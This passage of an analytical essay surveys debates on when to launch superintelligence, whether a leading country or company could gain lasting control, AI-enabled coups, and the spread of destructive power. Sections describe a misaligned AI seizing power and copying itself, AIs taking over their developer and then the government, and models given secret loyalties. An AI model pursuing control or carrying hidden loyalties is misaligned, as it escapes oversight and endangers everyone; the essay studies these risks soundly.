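The 97% is not the risk at which Bostrom thinks it best to launch, because waiting may reduce the risk. Let *m*₀ be the yearly death rate before the launch (1/40) and *m*₁ the rate after a successful one (1/1,400). If the initial risk is *q*₀ and falls at rate *k*, life expectancy is highest with a wait of

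*t* = (1/*k*) × ln[*q*₀(*m*₀ + *k*)/(*m*₀ − *m*₁)],

or no wait at all if this is negative. The rule amounts to launching when the risk has fallen to (*m*₀ − *m*₁)/(*m*₀ + *k*). This is nearly Binder's formula, with a death rate of 2.5% a year where he had an extinction risk of 0.1%. When safety work cuts the risk by 10% a year, the launch should come at about 19% instead of 1%. An initial risk of 20% would justify a wait of only eight months, and one of 50% a wait of about nine years.

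Some people have more to lose by waiting than others. The same formula gives a launch risk of 48% for someone with ten years left to live and 13% for someone with sixty, if each faces a constant death rate. Bostrom accepts that the old and the sick should generally prefer an earlier launch than the young and healthy.

Many people also care less about years of life in the distant future. The appendix in the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* gives the best waiting times when each year of life counts 3% less for every year that it lies in the future:

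| Yearly fall in risk from safety work | Initial risk 5% | Initial risk 20% | Initial risk 50% | Initial risk 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Launch at once | Launch at once | Never launch | Never launch |
| 1% | Launch at once | Launch at once | 29.1 years | 75.8 years |
| 10% | Launch at once | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 15.8 years |
| 50% | 7.5 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8.2 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

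A long wait is best when the initial risk is high and safety work is slow but still useful. When safety work is very fast, a short wait is enough. When it is very slow and the initial risk is moderate, too many people would die during a long wait that made the launch only slightly safer.

### What the delay buys

Safety work is unlikely to progress at a steady rate. Bostrom expects it to go fastest just after developers have built a system capable of superintelligence, because researchers can then test the system itself and use its abilities in their work. He imagines a few weeks or months of very rapid progress, about a year of fairly fast progress, and then a slowdown as the easier problems run out. A pause soon after the system is built would therefore improve safety far more than an equally long pause years earlier. Bostrom's advice is "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning that developers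 should move quickly until such a system exists, then pause for some months or a few years before deploying it fully. In some of his scenarios, it is worth speeding up the earlier work to reach the period of rapid safety progress sooner.

Bostrom would also base the length of the pause on test results, so that developers launch early if a system keeps passing and wait if it keeps failing. For this to work, developers must be willing to act on bad results and have a long enough lead over competitors to pause. He notes that leads among AI companies are currently a few months at most, and that a badly designed pause could do more harm than good.

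Nobody has measured how quickly safety research reduces the risk of catastrophe, so all these waiting times are based on guesses. The economist Li Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, treats that rate as the central unknown. In his model, a developer divides its computing power among customers, research on stronger AI models and research on safety. Its existing AI models carry state risk, and each step to a stronger one carries transition risk. Slowing down adds to the state risk and leaves the transition risk unchanged unless safety research improves in the meantime.

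Gan's main scenario uses the judgements of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, including a 75% chance of losing control of AI during 18 months of full-speed development. He then considers a developer that first uses all its computing power for safety research, then follows the same development path at most a year late. Because computing power keeps growing, the developer needs a smaller share of it to repeat the path and can devote the rest to safety. The risk falls to 8%, even at the lowest research productivity for which Gan can guarantee that the plan meets his monthly limit on danger. Customers lose about 13% of the value of five years of AI services. If safety research were much less productive than that, a year would not be enough to meet the limit.

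### Whose interests count

Bostrom's model counts extinction as the deaths of the people now alive and gives no weight to the loss of future generations. He acknowledges this omission, leaves the wider question for later work, and says that his results do not by themselves support any policy. They contrast with his 2003 argument that even very long delays could be worthwhile if they reduced existential risk.

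In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström calls this restriction "a kind of deniability clause". He fears that readers will take away the case for speed, while Bostrom can answer any complaint by saying he only calculated what one moral view implies. Häggström also objects that the model counts people's well-being but leaves out most of what they want. He doubts that an average person offered a life of a thousand years would accept even a 1% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030. He also criticises Bostrom for saying nothing about consent, and thinks developers should at least have the agreement of a solid majority of the world's population before taking such a risk.

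A reader in the discussion under *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* found another problem in a footnote, where Bostrom lets the risk of doom also mean the share of humanity that a launch is expected to kill. The first calculation then treats a 97% chance that everyone dies as equivalent to certainly killing 97% of people so that the other 3% can live for 1,400 years. Most people would find the second option monstrous. Others pointed out that the model includes no outcome worse than death, such as permanent servitude, and gives little weight to the chance that medicine will extend life without superintelligence. Bostrom agreed that progress in longevity medicine would be a good reason to wait longer.

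Bostrom replied that he doesn't endorse the restricted view as a whole. He sees it as one part of a more complicated morality, and thinks it helps to work out what each part implies before combining them. He also argued that governments come closer to serving their present citizens than to caring equally about everyone who might ever live, since they spend far more on current services than on problems such as nuclear waste. On legitimacy, he thought the outcome would probably depend on processes that were far from ideal, and that the practical question was how to improve them slightly.

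His point about governments is fair, but caring less about future people is very different from not caring at all whether there are any. Another commenter suggested testing how much this matters by supposing that people would give up 10% of their life expectancy for future generations. In Bostrom's simplest model, with an initial risk of 20% that falls by 10% a year, that sacrifice would allow a wait of nearly eleven years instead of eight months, which would lower the risk at launch from 19% to about 6%.

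## The view that the leader gains lasting control

Binder and Bostrom modelled the launch of superintelligence as if one developer could choose the date. In practice, several companies in at least two countries are trying to build it, and some writers think the first to succeed could rule the others from then on. They argue that self-improving AI would turn a small lead into a large one, that the large lead would bring military or economic dominance, and that the leader would use that dominance to stop anyone from ever catching up.

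### How a small lead could grow

The best-known version of this argument is in Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, which compares the length of the transition from human-level AI to superintelligence with the gap between the leading project and the next. If the transition takes days or weeks, the first project will almost certainly finish before the second one starts. If it takes decades, many projects will go through it side by side. In between, the outcome depends on when progress speeds up. Bostrom's "crossover" is the point where an AI contributes more to its own improvement than its developers and the rest of the world together. Suppose a project needs nine months to get from human level to the crossover, and three more to reach strong superintelligence. A project with a six-month lead will finish while its rival is still three months short of the crossover.

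Bostrom also gives a simple growth model in which outside researchers double the AI's capability every 18 months before the crossover. After it, the AI adds its own growing effort, so the next doubling takes 7.5 months, and capability rises a thousandfold in just under 18 months. If two such projects are six months apart, the follower has 79% of the leader's capability when the leader reaches the crossover, but only about 7% of it 17.5 months later, even though it is still six months behind.

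Copying normally helps rivals catch up, but Bostrom expects it to help less as the leader's advantage grows. A rival may lack the equipment or knowledge to use what it steals, and an AI that runs its own project has no disgruntled employees for competitors to bribe.

The economist Robin Hanson rejected the first step in a 2014 post on his blog, Overcoming Bias. In his view, "intelligence" is just a name for being good at many mental tasks, which takes thousands of separate skills, so there is no one place to improve it. A small project would have to improve those skills faster than the rest of the world, which is trying to do the same and sells its improvements to anyone who will pay. If the project kept its improvements secret, it would lose the revenue from selling them. Hanson compared the idea to someone in the year 1000 hearing that industry was coming and picturing a single blacksmith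 forging it.

This is a good objection if the leader is a small, secret project, but a weaker one if the leader is a company that spends tens of billions of dollars a year and whose models get better at law, programming and chemistry in the same training run.

### Aschenbrenner's version for states

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, applied the argument to governments in his June 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*. In the chapter *From AGI to Superintelligence* (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly human-level AI), he estimates that a leading company could soon run AI systems equivalent to 100 million human researchers. Because these systems would have to share a limited number of computers for their experiments, he expects research to go only about ten times faster, which would still fit a decade of progress in algorithms into a year.

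A later chapter, *The Free World Must Prevail*, argues that this would translate into military power. In the Gulf War of 1991, a US-led coalition destroyed the world's fourth-largest army in a 100-hour ground war. The coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost between 20,000 and 50,000 people and over 3,000 tanks. Aschenbrenner attributes the result to a technological lead of 20 to 30 years. Superintelligence could do decades of military research in a few years, so he thinks a lead of one to three years could be just as decisive, or a lead of months if the intelligence explosion is very rapid. He expects this to hold even against nuclear weapons, because better sensors would find submarines, swarms of tiny drones would sabotage missiles on the ground, and robot factories would build thousands of interceptors for each remaining missile.

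The comparison is weakened by two differences: Iraq had no nuclear weapons, and the coalition had spent years building and testing its equipment. A state with a lead in AI would still have to manufacture its drones and interceptors, and Aschenbrenner allows that limits in robotics could delay this by a few years. A lead of months would run out before the weapons were ready. It could still be enough if hacking alone could disable an enemy's forces, which he considers possible.

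The defender's task is also easier. Wu (2022), in *Possibilities and Implications of the Multi-AI Competition*, argues that acquiring the means to resist domination usually takes less time than acquiring the means to dominate. A nuclear power, for example, needs only a few warheads to survive a first strike. Dario Amodei of Anthropic claims less than lasting control for the leader. As *Counter-considerations on AI arms races* points out, he writes of "robust military superiority", which might win most wars without making it safe to attack a nuclear power.

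Aschenbrenner argues that the threat of coups and uprisings has kept every past dictatorship from being permanent, and that robot soldiers and police who obeyed one person would remove that threat. He thinks a lead would make permanent control possible, but that the outcome would depend on who held the lead. He mainly fears China, which he thinks could catch up by stealing the key algorithms from poorly guarded American laboratories. If the US and its allies had a secure lead of about two years, he would have them offer to share the peaceful benefits with China and not interfere in its affairs, provided China accepted rules on safety and the spread of weapons.

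### Outgrowing the rest of the world

A country might become dominant without threatening anyone. Tom Davidson, who co-wrote the analysis of the three feedback loops, explores this route in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025). At present, if two countries grow at the same steady rate, their relative sizes stay the same. Once AI and robots do all the work, a country can spend its output on more workers, who produce more output, so growth may get faster as the economy gets bigger. Davidson represents this with the formula

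*Y*(*t*) = *Y*₀/(1 − *kY*₀*t*),

where *Y*₀ is output at the start, *t* is the time in years, and *k* sets how strongly size speeds up growth. The growth rate at any moment is *k* × *Y*, so an economy twice as large grows twice as fast. The table shows two economies that don't trade or share technology, with starting sizes of 60 and 40 and a *k* of 0.001 a year.

| Year | Leader's output | Leader's growth rate | Follower's output | Follower's growth rate | Leader's share of the total |
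|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 6% | 40 | 4% | 60% |
| 5 | 86 | 9% | 50 | 5% | 63% |
| 10 | 150 | 15% | 67 | 7% | 69% |
| 15 | 600 | 60% | 100 | 10% | 86% |
| 16 | 1,500 | 150% | 111 | 11% | 93% |

Little changes for ten years, and then the leader pulls away. The formula gives infinite output after 16 years and 8 months, so it can only describe the period before the leader reaches physical limits.

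Davidson then considers four objections, beginning with trade. Countries that trade freely grow more like one large economy than like several small ones. The US produces about 25% of world output. If the countries producing the other 75% traded among themselves, they would grow three times as fast as an isolated US. A country or bloc therefore needs more than half of world output before it can outgrow everyone else. The US and its allies together already produce more than half. Davidson thinks a lead in AI could take the US that far by itself, because Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the industrial revolution. He says a similar rise would give the US about 70%, which fits an eightfold increase in the ratio of American to foreign output, from 1:3 to 8:3.

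The second objection is that no country makes everything it needs. To do without ASML, the Dutch maker of chip-printing machines, American companies would have to rediscover everything it has learned. Davidson imagines that a sudden end to trade might cut every country's output to a third. But the leader would keep its share of world output, and it could threaten to stop trading in order to get favourable terms, or withdraw from trade gradually. He adds that the loss might not last long in an economy that doubled every year or every week.

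In the example above, a leader that broke off trade in year 0 and lost two-thirds of its output would need 33 years to recover it, but one that waited until year 15 would need only three years and four months. A country that wanted to outgrow the world would therefore do best to keep trading until growth was very fast, but waiting would give other countries more time to copy its technology.

The objection Davidson takes most seriously is that others could catch up by copying the leader. Japan and China grew much faster than the US for decades by adopting what others had invented. AI can be copied too. OpenAI's announcement of o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers, was enough to make such models much easier for competitors to reproduce. Customers can train their own models on the outputs of a model they pay to use, and anyone who buys a robot can take it apart to see how it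 works.

American AI companies would also profit from letting their technology spread. Most of the world's factories and workers are outside the US, so these companies would compete to sell their systems' advice to German manufacturers, for example, and the new robots would then be in Germany. To prevent this, the US government would have to ban its own companies from making very profitable sales to friendly democracies as well as rivals.

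The last objection is that a majority of partners might refuse to outgrow the rest for fear of setting a precedent. If 51 of 100 equal partners outgrew the other 49, 26 of the 51 could later do the same to the remaining 25. Davidson doubts that this fear would stop a bloc with a shared ideology, or a single country whose government could prevent any region from breaking away.

He tentatively concludes that the leading country probably could outgrow the rest of the world, but only through a well-coordinated effort to keep its technology from spreading. He suggests that the US and its allies might extend their controls on chip exports to outgrow authoritarian states, or that a small group might seize a government and order its companies to stop selling abroad. He doesn't know whether anyone will make the effort.

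Even a successful effort might not produce lasting dominance. The follower in the table is on the same curve as the leader, 8 years and 4 months behind, and would catch up once the leader reached the limits of technology. Davidson answers that the leader could keep its advantage by claiming resources in space, since less than a billionth of the Sun's energy reaches the Earth. A country with 90% of world output could claim 90% of the solar system's resources while it was still ahead, and its share would then no longer depend on better technology. He leaves open whether a country with 60% of world output could claim far more than 60% of those resources.

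A single company would find all this much harder. Davidson supposes that a company has $1 trillion of robots and factories and nine months before a rival matches its AI. The rest of the world has roughly $400 trillion of physical capital, so the company would have to double its capital every month to overtake it. He had estimated that doubling would take about a year just after human-level AI, which would give the company $1.7 trillion after nine months. He has since said that faster doubling is more plausible if a software intelligence explosion comes first.

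### Whether copying could keep pace

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher and co-author of the scenario *AI 2027*, replied that diffusion would slow sharply once AI did the work. Diffusion now depends on people leaking secrets, taking products apart and refitting factories, all at human speed. If the leader's research ran at a hundred times the normal pace, a competitor that spent six months copying a product would end up with something fifty years out of date by ordinary standards. Spies would also have nobody to recruit, because no human would know the important secrets.

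Davidson answered that AI can copy as well as invent, and that copying should be quicker because it starts with more clues. The two were picturing different situations. Davidson had assumed that a country such as Germany could rent AI nearly as good as the leader's, while Kokotajlo had assumed that one country had superintelligence and nobody else would for at least months. Davidson accepted that a six-month gap during a very fast software explosion might be too wide to close by copying. But he argued that software improvements would eventually run out and other countries would then get equally good AI, so they could still catch up if building an economy of robots took many years. Kokotajlo thinks building one would take much less time.

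Kokotajlo had earlier argued that faster progress shortens the lead needed for a decisive strategic advantage (DSA), from about 30 years in the industrial age to between 0.3 and 3 years in an age of AI. *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, from around January 2021, corrects this argument, which had overlooked that faster progress also shortens the leads themselves. If everyone innovates ten times faster, a stock of secret ideas that was worth three years is worth less than four months. A leader can keep the same lead in time only if it makes its own progress. If 90% of its new ideas come from work that its rivals can also read, the lead shrinks quickly. Kokotajlo guessed that a company that did 30% of the important research might still get far enough ahead. His reply to Davidson is therefore most convincing for an intelligence explosion inside a single organisation that publishes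 nothing.

### Taking power at home

A small group could also use AI against its own country, even without a lead over other states. Every ruler so far has depended on soldiers, police and officials, who sometimes refuse orders. In August 1991, a KGB special unit declined to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup against Mikhail Gorbachev collapsed. If machines did those jobs, they would carry out such an order unless their designers had built them to refuse it.

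*AI-enabled coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) describes three ways this could happen. A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obeyed no one else. Someone at an AI company could give a model a secret loyalty, which it might pass on to later models it helped build, including those that controlled weapons. Or a few people could keep the most capable AI to themselves and use it to plan, hack and persuade on a scale nobody else could match.

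A person who seized power with an obedient AI workforce would also have no fellow conspirators to fear. Bostrom imagines a hundred people, sixty of whom could seize power and exclude the rest. Thirty-five of the sixty could then exclude the other twenty-five, and so on, so each of them has a reason to stick to the existing rules.

Unlike the economic route, a coup could give a group enough control of the leading country to ban exports even if companies and voters objected. But a coup is easier to guard against than a foreign rival's progress, since developers can train models to refuse to help with one, let outside auditors search for hidden loyalties, and give several independent bodies access to the same capabilities. These safeguards would do little good if the plotters were in charge of them.

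### If the AI itself takes control

If a misaligned AI seized power, no person would be in charge, not even the people who built it. Its rule could also last longer than a human's, since it could copy itself and would never have to retire. Human rulers grow old, quarrel over the succession and sometimes change their minds. They also need food and breathable air, which gives them a selfish reason to keep the Earth habitable that an AI might not share.

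Bostrom also argues that an AI might be more willing to gamble than a state. A state wouldn't normally risk all its territory for a 10% chance of getting ten times as much, because it values extra land less than the land it already has. An AI might value every additional unit of resources as much as the last, and so might gamble on gaining control of the world. Like his argument that a superintelligence would keep its goals, this assumes an AI with a single top goal, in this case to get as much as possible of one thing.

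If the first superintelligence were misaligned, an American lead over China would determine which country built it but would not protect the United States from it.

A human coup could also lead to an AI coup. A commenter under *AI-enabled coups* notes that plotters would have to trust AI to seize power for them and couldn't easily use other people to check it. A misaligned system would hardly get a better opportunity to take power itself. If it did hand power to the plotters, that would at least be evidence that it was aligned with them. In his 2021 review, Kokotajlo usually imagines the opposite order, in which AIs first take over the company that built or bought them, and the company then gains control of the government through lobbying and activism.

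### Whether someone has to choose it

Power could shift a long way without anybody planning it. In the table above, growth in both economies is enough to raise the leader's share from 60% to 86%, provided that technology doesn't spread between them. Lasting control also requires deliberate action. Even Kokotajlo, who expects copying to fail, thinks the leader would at some point have to conquer territory or claim space, because the rest of the world would otherwise eventually catch up.

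A leader with the chance to gain lasting control may not take it. The US was the only country with nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949. Bertrand Russell and John von Neumann were among those who wanted it to use or threaten a first strike before the Soviet Union could build a bomb. Instead, the US proposed in 1946 to hand nuclear technology to an international agency, but Stalin refused. The US probably could not have conquered the Soviet Union with the few bombs it had. Bostrom thinks it might have been able to dominate the world, but with an almost unthinkable loss of lives and money. He warns that a state able to disarm every other country without killing anyone would find a first strike much more tempting. American restraint is therefore only limited evidence that a leader with superintelligence would hold back.

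The US has also not so far made the effort Davidson describes. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, which checks the forecasts in *Situational Awareness* against events, finds that commercial deals and looser export controls depart from the security response Aschenbrenner expected.

The argument shows that a leader who pursues lasting control could gain it, and that a singularity could make this far easier than it has ever been. It doesn't show that such control is inevitable, because a leader would generally have to choose to pursue it. The main exception is a misaligned AI, which could pursue control without any person deciding that it should. A very fast intelligence explosion inside one company would nearly be another exception, since a handful of people might make the decision and the rest of the world might not find out in time to object.

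## The view that destructive power spreads to more hands

If a leader couldn't keep its technology to itself, no country would gain lasting control, but dangerous abilities would reach people nobody would trust with them. On this view, the arrival of superintelligence might prolong or deepen the period of vulnerability. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) illustrates the trend with rough figures for the harm one person could do: five victims with a rock, a hundred with an early bomb and 250,000 with a nuclear weapon in 1945. The last figure is misleading because nobody could have built or delivered that weapon alone. The worry is that one person could build and deliver future weapons.

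### Bostrom's vulnerable world

An atomic bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard to make. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom imagines a world where sending an electric current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass has the same effect as a bomb. In that world, physicists couldn't keep the secret for long, and no government could remove all the glass, metal and batteries from circulation. Millions of people would be able to destroy a city, and some of them would do it. Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn, where a black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. He thinks humanity has avoided drawing one so far only by luck.

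Bostrom's hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless civilisation leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, states can't reliably stop individuals and small groups from committing serious crimes, and nothing reliably makes states cooperate when their vital interests are at stake. People's motives also vary so much that a few, the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves. Bostrom defines devastation as the death of at least 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output for over a decade. He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

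He distinguishes four types of vulnerability:

| Type | Who would cause the devastation | Example | What might prevent it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A few people with destructive motives and an easily made weapon | Easy nuclear weapons | Policing that stops almost every attempt, in every country |
| 2a | Powerful states with a strong incentive to attack | A nuclear first strike that prevents retaliation | An authority that can make states disarm |
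| 2b | Very many people, each doing slight damage for ordinary reasons | Global warming of 15 to 20°C | Limits that every country enforces |
| 0 | People who use a technology without knowing its hidden danger | A physics experiment that destroys the Earth | More caution, if everyone who follows is equally careful |

The spread of destructive power mainly threatens to create a Type 1 vulnerability. A weapon that does more harm can create one even if it is harder to make. If five semi-skilled people needed a year to build one small nuclear bomb, most cities would probably survive. If the same effort produced a pathogen that could kill billions from a single release, Bostrom expects civilisation would probably end within a few years, because only one group would have to succeed.

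### The arithmetic of many actors

Sotos (2017), in *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations*, puts this in a formula. If *E* actors can each end civilisation, and each has a chance *P* of doing so in any year, the chance that civilisation survives for *y* years is

(1 − *P*)^(*E* × *y*).

The table assumes that *P* is one in a million.

| Capable actors | Chance of catastrophe in one year | Chance in ten years | Time until the chance reaches 50% |
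|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 1% | 690 years |
| 10,000 | 1% | 10% | 69 years |
| 100,000 | 10% | 63% | 7 years |
| 1,000,000 | 63% | Over 99.9% | 8 months |

Nobody in the last row is any more dangerous than anybody in the first. There are just more of them.

To estimate how large *E* could become, Sotos searched a database of medical research for papers on genetic techniques published between 2008 and 2015. He found over 1.5 million authors, about 180,000 of whom had written five or more. Far fewer people engineer organisms, and he doesn't suggest that these authors could end civilisation now. But he thinks a few new techniques could quickly raise *E* to 10,000. With *E* that high, the chance of catastrophe would reach 1% in ten years even if *P* were only one in ten million.

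AI could increase *E* without anyone training for years. Dario Amodei of Anthropic, quoted in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), worries most about biology. He thinks disturbed, unskilled people might gain the most from AI that made mass killing easier.

The value of *P* is a guess, and the formula rests on simplifying assumptions. It treats the actors as independent, although one attack could inspire imitators or provoke a crackdown. It also treats each year as independent of earlier ones. That suits accidents and sudden impulses, but if the danger came from a fixed set of committed people, each year without an attack would be some evidence that there were none. Sotos also assumes that every attack succeeds. The table is therefore better evidence of how risk grows with the number of actors than of how large the risk is.

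### Weapons before defences

Even if every weapon has a defence, it matters which arrives first. Michael Nielsen, a scientist at the Astera Institute, points out in *Which Future?* (2026) that many defences require a whole society to act together, which it can do only as fast as its institutions allow. He expects superintelligence to speed up the discovery of threats much more than this kind of response.

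Suppose that every ten years researchers discover a new weapon that could kill millions, that they find a defence three years later, and that society takes another five years to install it. People are exposed to each weapon for eight years. Now suppose that AI makes research ten times faster but installation still takes five years. A new weapon appears every year, and people are exposed to each one for 5.3 years. They face about five undefended weapons at a time, where before they never faced more than one. This could still be safer overall because, as Trammell and Aschenbrenner argued, humanity gets through the dangerous discoveries sooner. But if society can install only one defence at a time, the delays add up. The tenth weapon appears in year 10 and has no working defence until year 51.

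*Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (2025) simulates a similar gap. In its most extreme scenario, the tools that help a state build a bomb improve almost exponentially, while the tools for detecting a bomb programme improve in steps. These curves are assumptions, so the simulation shows only how the gap could open.

An aligned superintelligence might install defences much faster, and Bostrom's 2003 argument depended on it arriving before the worst weapons. But an AI could help a novice make a weapon without being superintelligent, so that kind of AI might come years before one that could protect the world. Forethought expects an explosion of new technology to raise the yearly risk of global catastrophe significantly for many years. It adds that the prospect of a defence can itself be dangerous, because a leading military power that expected its rivals to get one might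 strike first, while it still had the advantage.

Some weapons may never have an affordable defence. Bostrom calls a world with such a weapon permanently vulnerable, unless people lose the ability to make it. In Thorstad's model, risk would then stay high after the transition, and surviving it would not lead to a safe future.

### Nielsen's argument about power

Nielsen (2025) argues in *ASI existential risk* that the danger of superintelligence comes from the power the machines would release, whoever wields it, so aligning them wouldn't remove the danger.

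Nielsen starts from the claim that deep understanding can always be used for both good and harm. Quantum mechanics led to both modern electronics and nuclear weapons, and he doubts anyone could have had one without the other. A company can train its AI to refuse dangerous requests, but armies, open-source developers and people who dislike any limit on inquiry will want different limits. Users can also remove safeguards from models they are free to modify. He cites a group led by the biologist Kevin Esvelt that spent only a few hundred dollars to make an openly available model far more helpful to someone seeking a pandemic agent. So even if every leading company succeeded in aligning its systems, others would build or modify systems that helped with anything.

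A few of the people who gained destructive power would want a catastrophe. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had more than 10,000 recruits by the mid-1990s, some with scientific expertise, and its leaders tried to bring about the apocalypse they had predicted. Their chemical and biological attacks affected thousands of people but fell far short of that aim. Nielsen fears that AI would give such groups the competence they have lacked.

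He concludes that much alignment work is counterproductive because it makes AI easier to sell, which speeds up the arrival of dangerous capabilities. He would put more effort into making the world outside the AI safe. People manage fire this way, with building codes, alarms and fire brigades rather than matches that can't burn a house down. By 2014, the United States was spending over $300 billion a year on fire safety.

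Some readers of Nielsen's essay objected that outside defences only buy time, and that only an aligned superintelligence could keep the world safe permanently. It could do so if it were powerful enough to stop everyone else's unrestricted systems, but it would then hold the kind of supreme power that other writers fear. The reader who made this case most directly accepted that the superintelligence would have to dissolve existing human institutions. Another suggested telling it to leave those institutions alone and intervene only against threats close to existential.

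Another reader pointed out that AIs in control of robots and infrastructure could kill everyone without inventing any new weapon. Nielsen agrees that AI mustn't go rogue, and treats loss of control as one case of his wider problem. His argument gives a convincing reason to think that alignment isn't enough. Whether alignment work does more harm than good is a separate question, which depends on how much it speeds up AI and how much it reduces the risk of losing control.

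The argument also depends on whether there are cheap and simple ways to end humanity, which Nielsen (2023) calls "recipes for ruin". In *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, he calls the alternative the Friendly World Hypothesis, which holds that humanity is extremely unlikely ever to reach capabilities that make its destruction nearly inevitable, even with today's weak policing and global governance. In a friendly world, governments could leave basic science open and ban only particular products, such as leaded petrol. Nielsen assumed for most of his life that he lived in such a world, but has come to doubt it.

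Humanity's survival so far is weak evidence that the world is friendly, because a recipe for ruin could stay hidden until people understood enough to find it. Nielsen imagines a planet with magnesium sand and a carbon dioxide atmosphere, where fire is unknown. Magnesium can burn in carbon dioxide, but the inhabitants might think a worldwide fire absurd until they had learned enough chemistry to start one. He made only basic checks of the chemistry. He now prefers to ask how vulnerable the world is, since the answer changes with technology and institutions. He thinks the great powers couldn't have ended humanity in 1900 but plausibly could by 1960, at enormous expense, and that much smaller groups can now plausibly cause world-changing destruction through bioengineering.

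### Defensive AI for everyone

If AI gave a million people the means to attack, it could also help everyone defend themselves. In the last row of the arithmetic table, a million actors make an average of one attempt a year between them. Defences that stopped 99% of attempts would lower the risk to about 1% a year, which still adds up to 63% over a century. Stopping 99.9% would leave a risk of about 10% per century. To reach the 0.1% per century at which humanity has a long future in Thorstad's examples, defences would have to stop 99.999%. Airlines have cut deaths per passenger by a factor of about 50 in fifty years, equivalent to stopping 98%, but they were mostly dealing with accidents rather than enemies looking for gaps.

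Having more defenders than attackers doesn't guarantee such rates. If everyone relies on similar AI, an attack that gets past one person's defences may get past everybody's. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) notes that threats of retaliation don't work once terrorists have the technology, so society would need a real defence against each weapon. It warns that this may be hopeless if some weapons are much easier to make than to stop. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) therefore recommends spreading technologies that favour defence and restricting those that could cause a catastrophe and favour attack. Universal access could cancel out the added risk from more potential attackers only for technologies that strongly favour defence, and somebody would have to control access to the rest.

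### Whether safety requires concentrated power

Bostrom considers four general remedies: restricting technology, changing people's motives, much stronger policing and effective global governance. He rejects halting all technological progress because it is unrealistic and because permanent stagnation would itself be an existential catastrophe. He favours slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones, but this may only buy time.

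Changing people's motives would help little. Bostrom estimates that halving the number of would-be destroyers would cut Type 1 risk by only 5% or 10%, because nobody knows how many of them a catastrophe would take. Suppose the number needed is equally likely to fall anywhere across the five powers of ten from one person to 100,000. Halving the number of destroyers then makes a difference in only about 6% of cases. In the rest, either enough of them remain or there were too few to begin with.

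The remaining options are policing and global governance. Bostrom illustrates the most extreme policing with a "High-tech Panopticon", in which everyone wears a neck tag with cameras and microphones. AI watches the recordings and alerts officers to anything suspicious. At $140 per person a year, it would cost less than 1% of world output. Every country would need something equally effective, because an attacker could shelter in any country without it. A global authority might have to compel countries that refused.

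Bostrom acknowledges that this could help despots suppress rebellion and make a bad world government permanent. He doesn't claim that the benefits outweigh these dangers, but he notes that, for his hypothesis, one superpower dominant enough to impose safety measures on other states would be sufficient. Fear that power will spread can thus lead people to argue for the lasting control that other writers fear, and fear of that control can lead people to argue for giving everyone powerful AI.

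Waiting for clear evidence of a black ball might not work, because such a system would take years to build and the warning could come only hours or days ahead. Bostrom suggests that states could build the system in advance and leave most of it switched off. He admits that this would create "turnkey totalitarianism", but building the system carefully beforehand might prevent a worse one from being built in a panic.

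The astronomer Milan Ćirković objects in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect* that surveillance could create more of the people it is meant to catch. He argues that totalitarian rule drives some people to despise humanity, so tighter control could produce more would-be destroyers, which would lead to still tighter control. His main illustration is a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem*, so the size of the effect is unknown. It would have to be large to outweigh the protection surveillance provides. A system that stopped 99% of attacks would still reduce the risk even if it made attempts ten times as common. But if that system later broke down, there would be ten times as many attempts and nothing to stop them.

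Less drastic controls may be enough when a weapon depends on something scarce. Ted Taylor, a leading American nuclear weapons designer, said he knew a very simple way to make a bomb, but controls on plutonium and enriched uranium have helped limit nuclear weapons to nine states without surveillance of every physicist. Bostrom suggests that a few closely monitored companies could make DNA to order, so that laboratories wouldn't have their own machines. Nielsen hopes that cryptography could limit what the monitors learn, for example by screening DNA orders while they remain encrypted. He doesn't think anyone yet knows how to build a whole surveillance system that protects people without giving the watchers too much power.

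The scarce ingredient could also be AI itself. Governments could let only a few organisations use the most capable models. This would keep dangerous help from most people, but it would give those organisations an advantage over everyone else, including the advantage needed for a coup, so safeguards against coups would matter even more. If capable models became widely available and could help people turn common materials into weapons, no scarce ingredient would be left to control, and societies would have to rely on defences or watch everyone.

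## The view that no sudden break is coming

It seems that the leader could gain lasting control, or the danger could end early, only if machine intelligence grows very fast and changes the world soon afterwards. Thorstad, the philosopher who modelled the time of perils, doubts that it will grow that fast. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor doubt that even fast growth would change the world suddenly.

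### Thorstad's growth objections

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad criticises the strong claim that the intelligence of self-improving machines will grow at an accelerating rate until it is orders of magnitude beyond a human's. A quantity that grows by 2% a year takes almost 350 years to increase a thousandfold, and one that doubles every two years takes 20. Most writers on the intelligence explosion therefore assume hyperbolic growth, in which each doubling takes less time than the last and the curve reaches infinity on a finite date. World population once seemed to grow this way, and a 1960 model predicted that it would become infinite by 2026. The projections Thorstad cites instead show it levelling off at around 11 billion by 2100. He doesn't rule out an intelligence explosion, but he argues that such an unusual claim needs very strong evidence.

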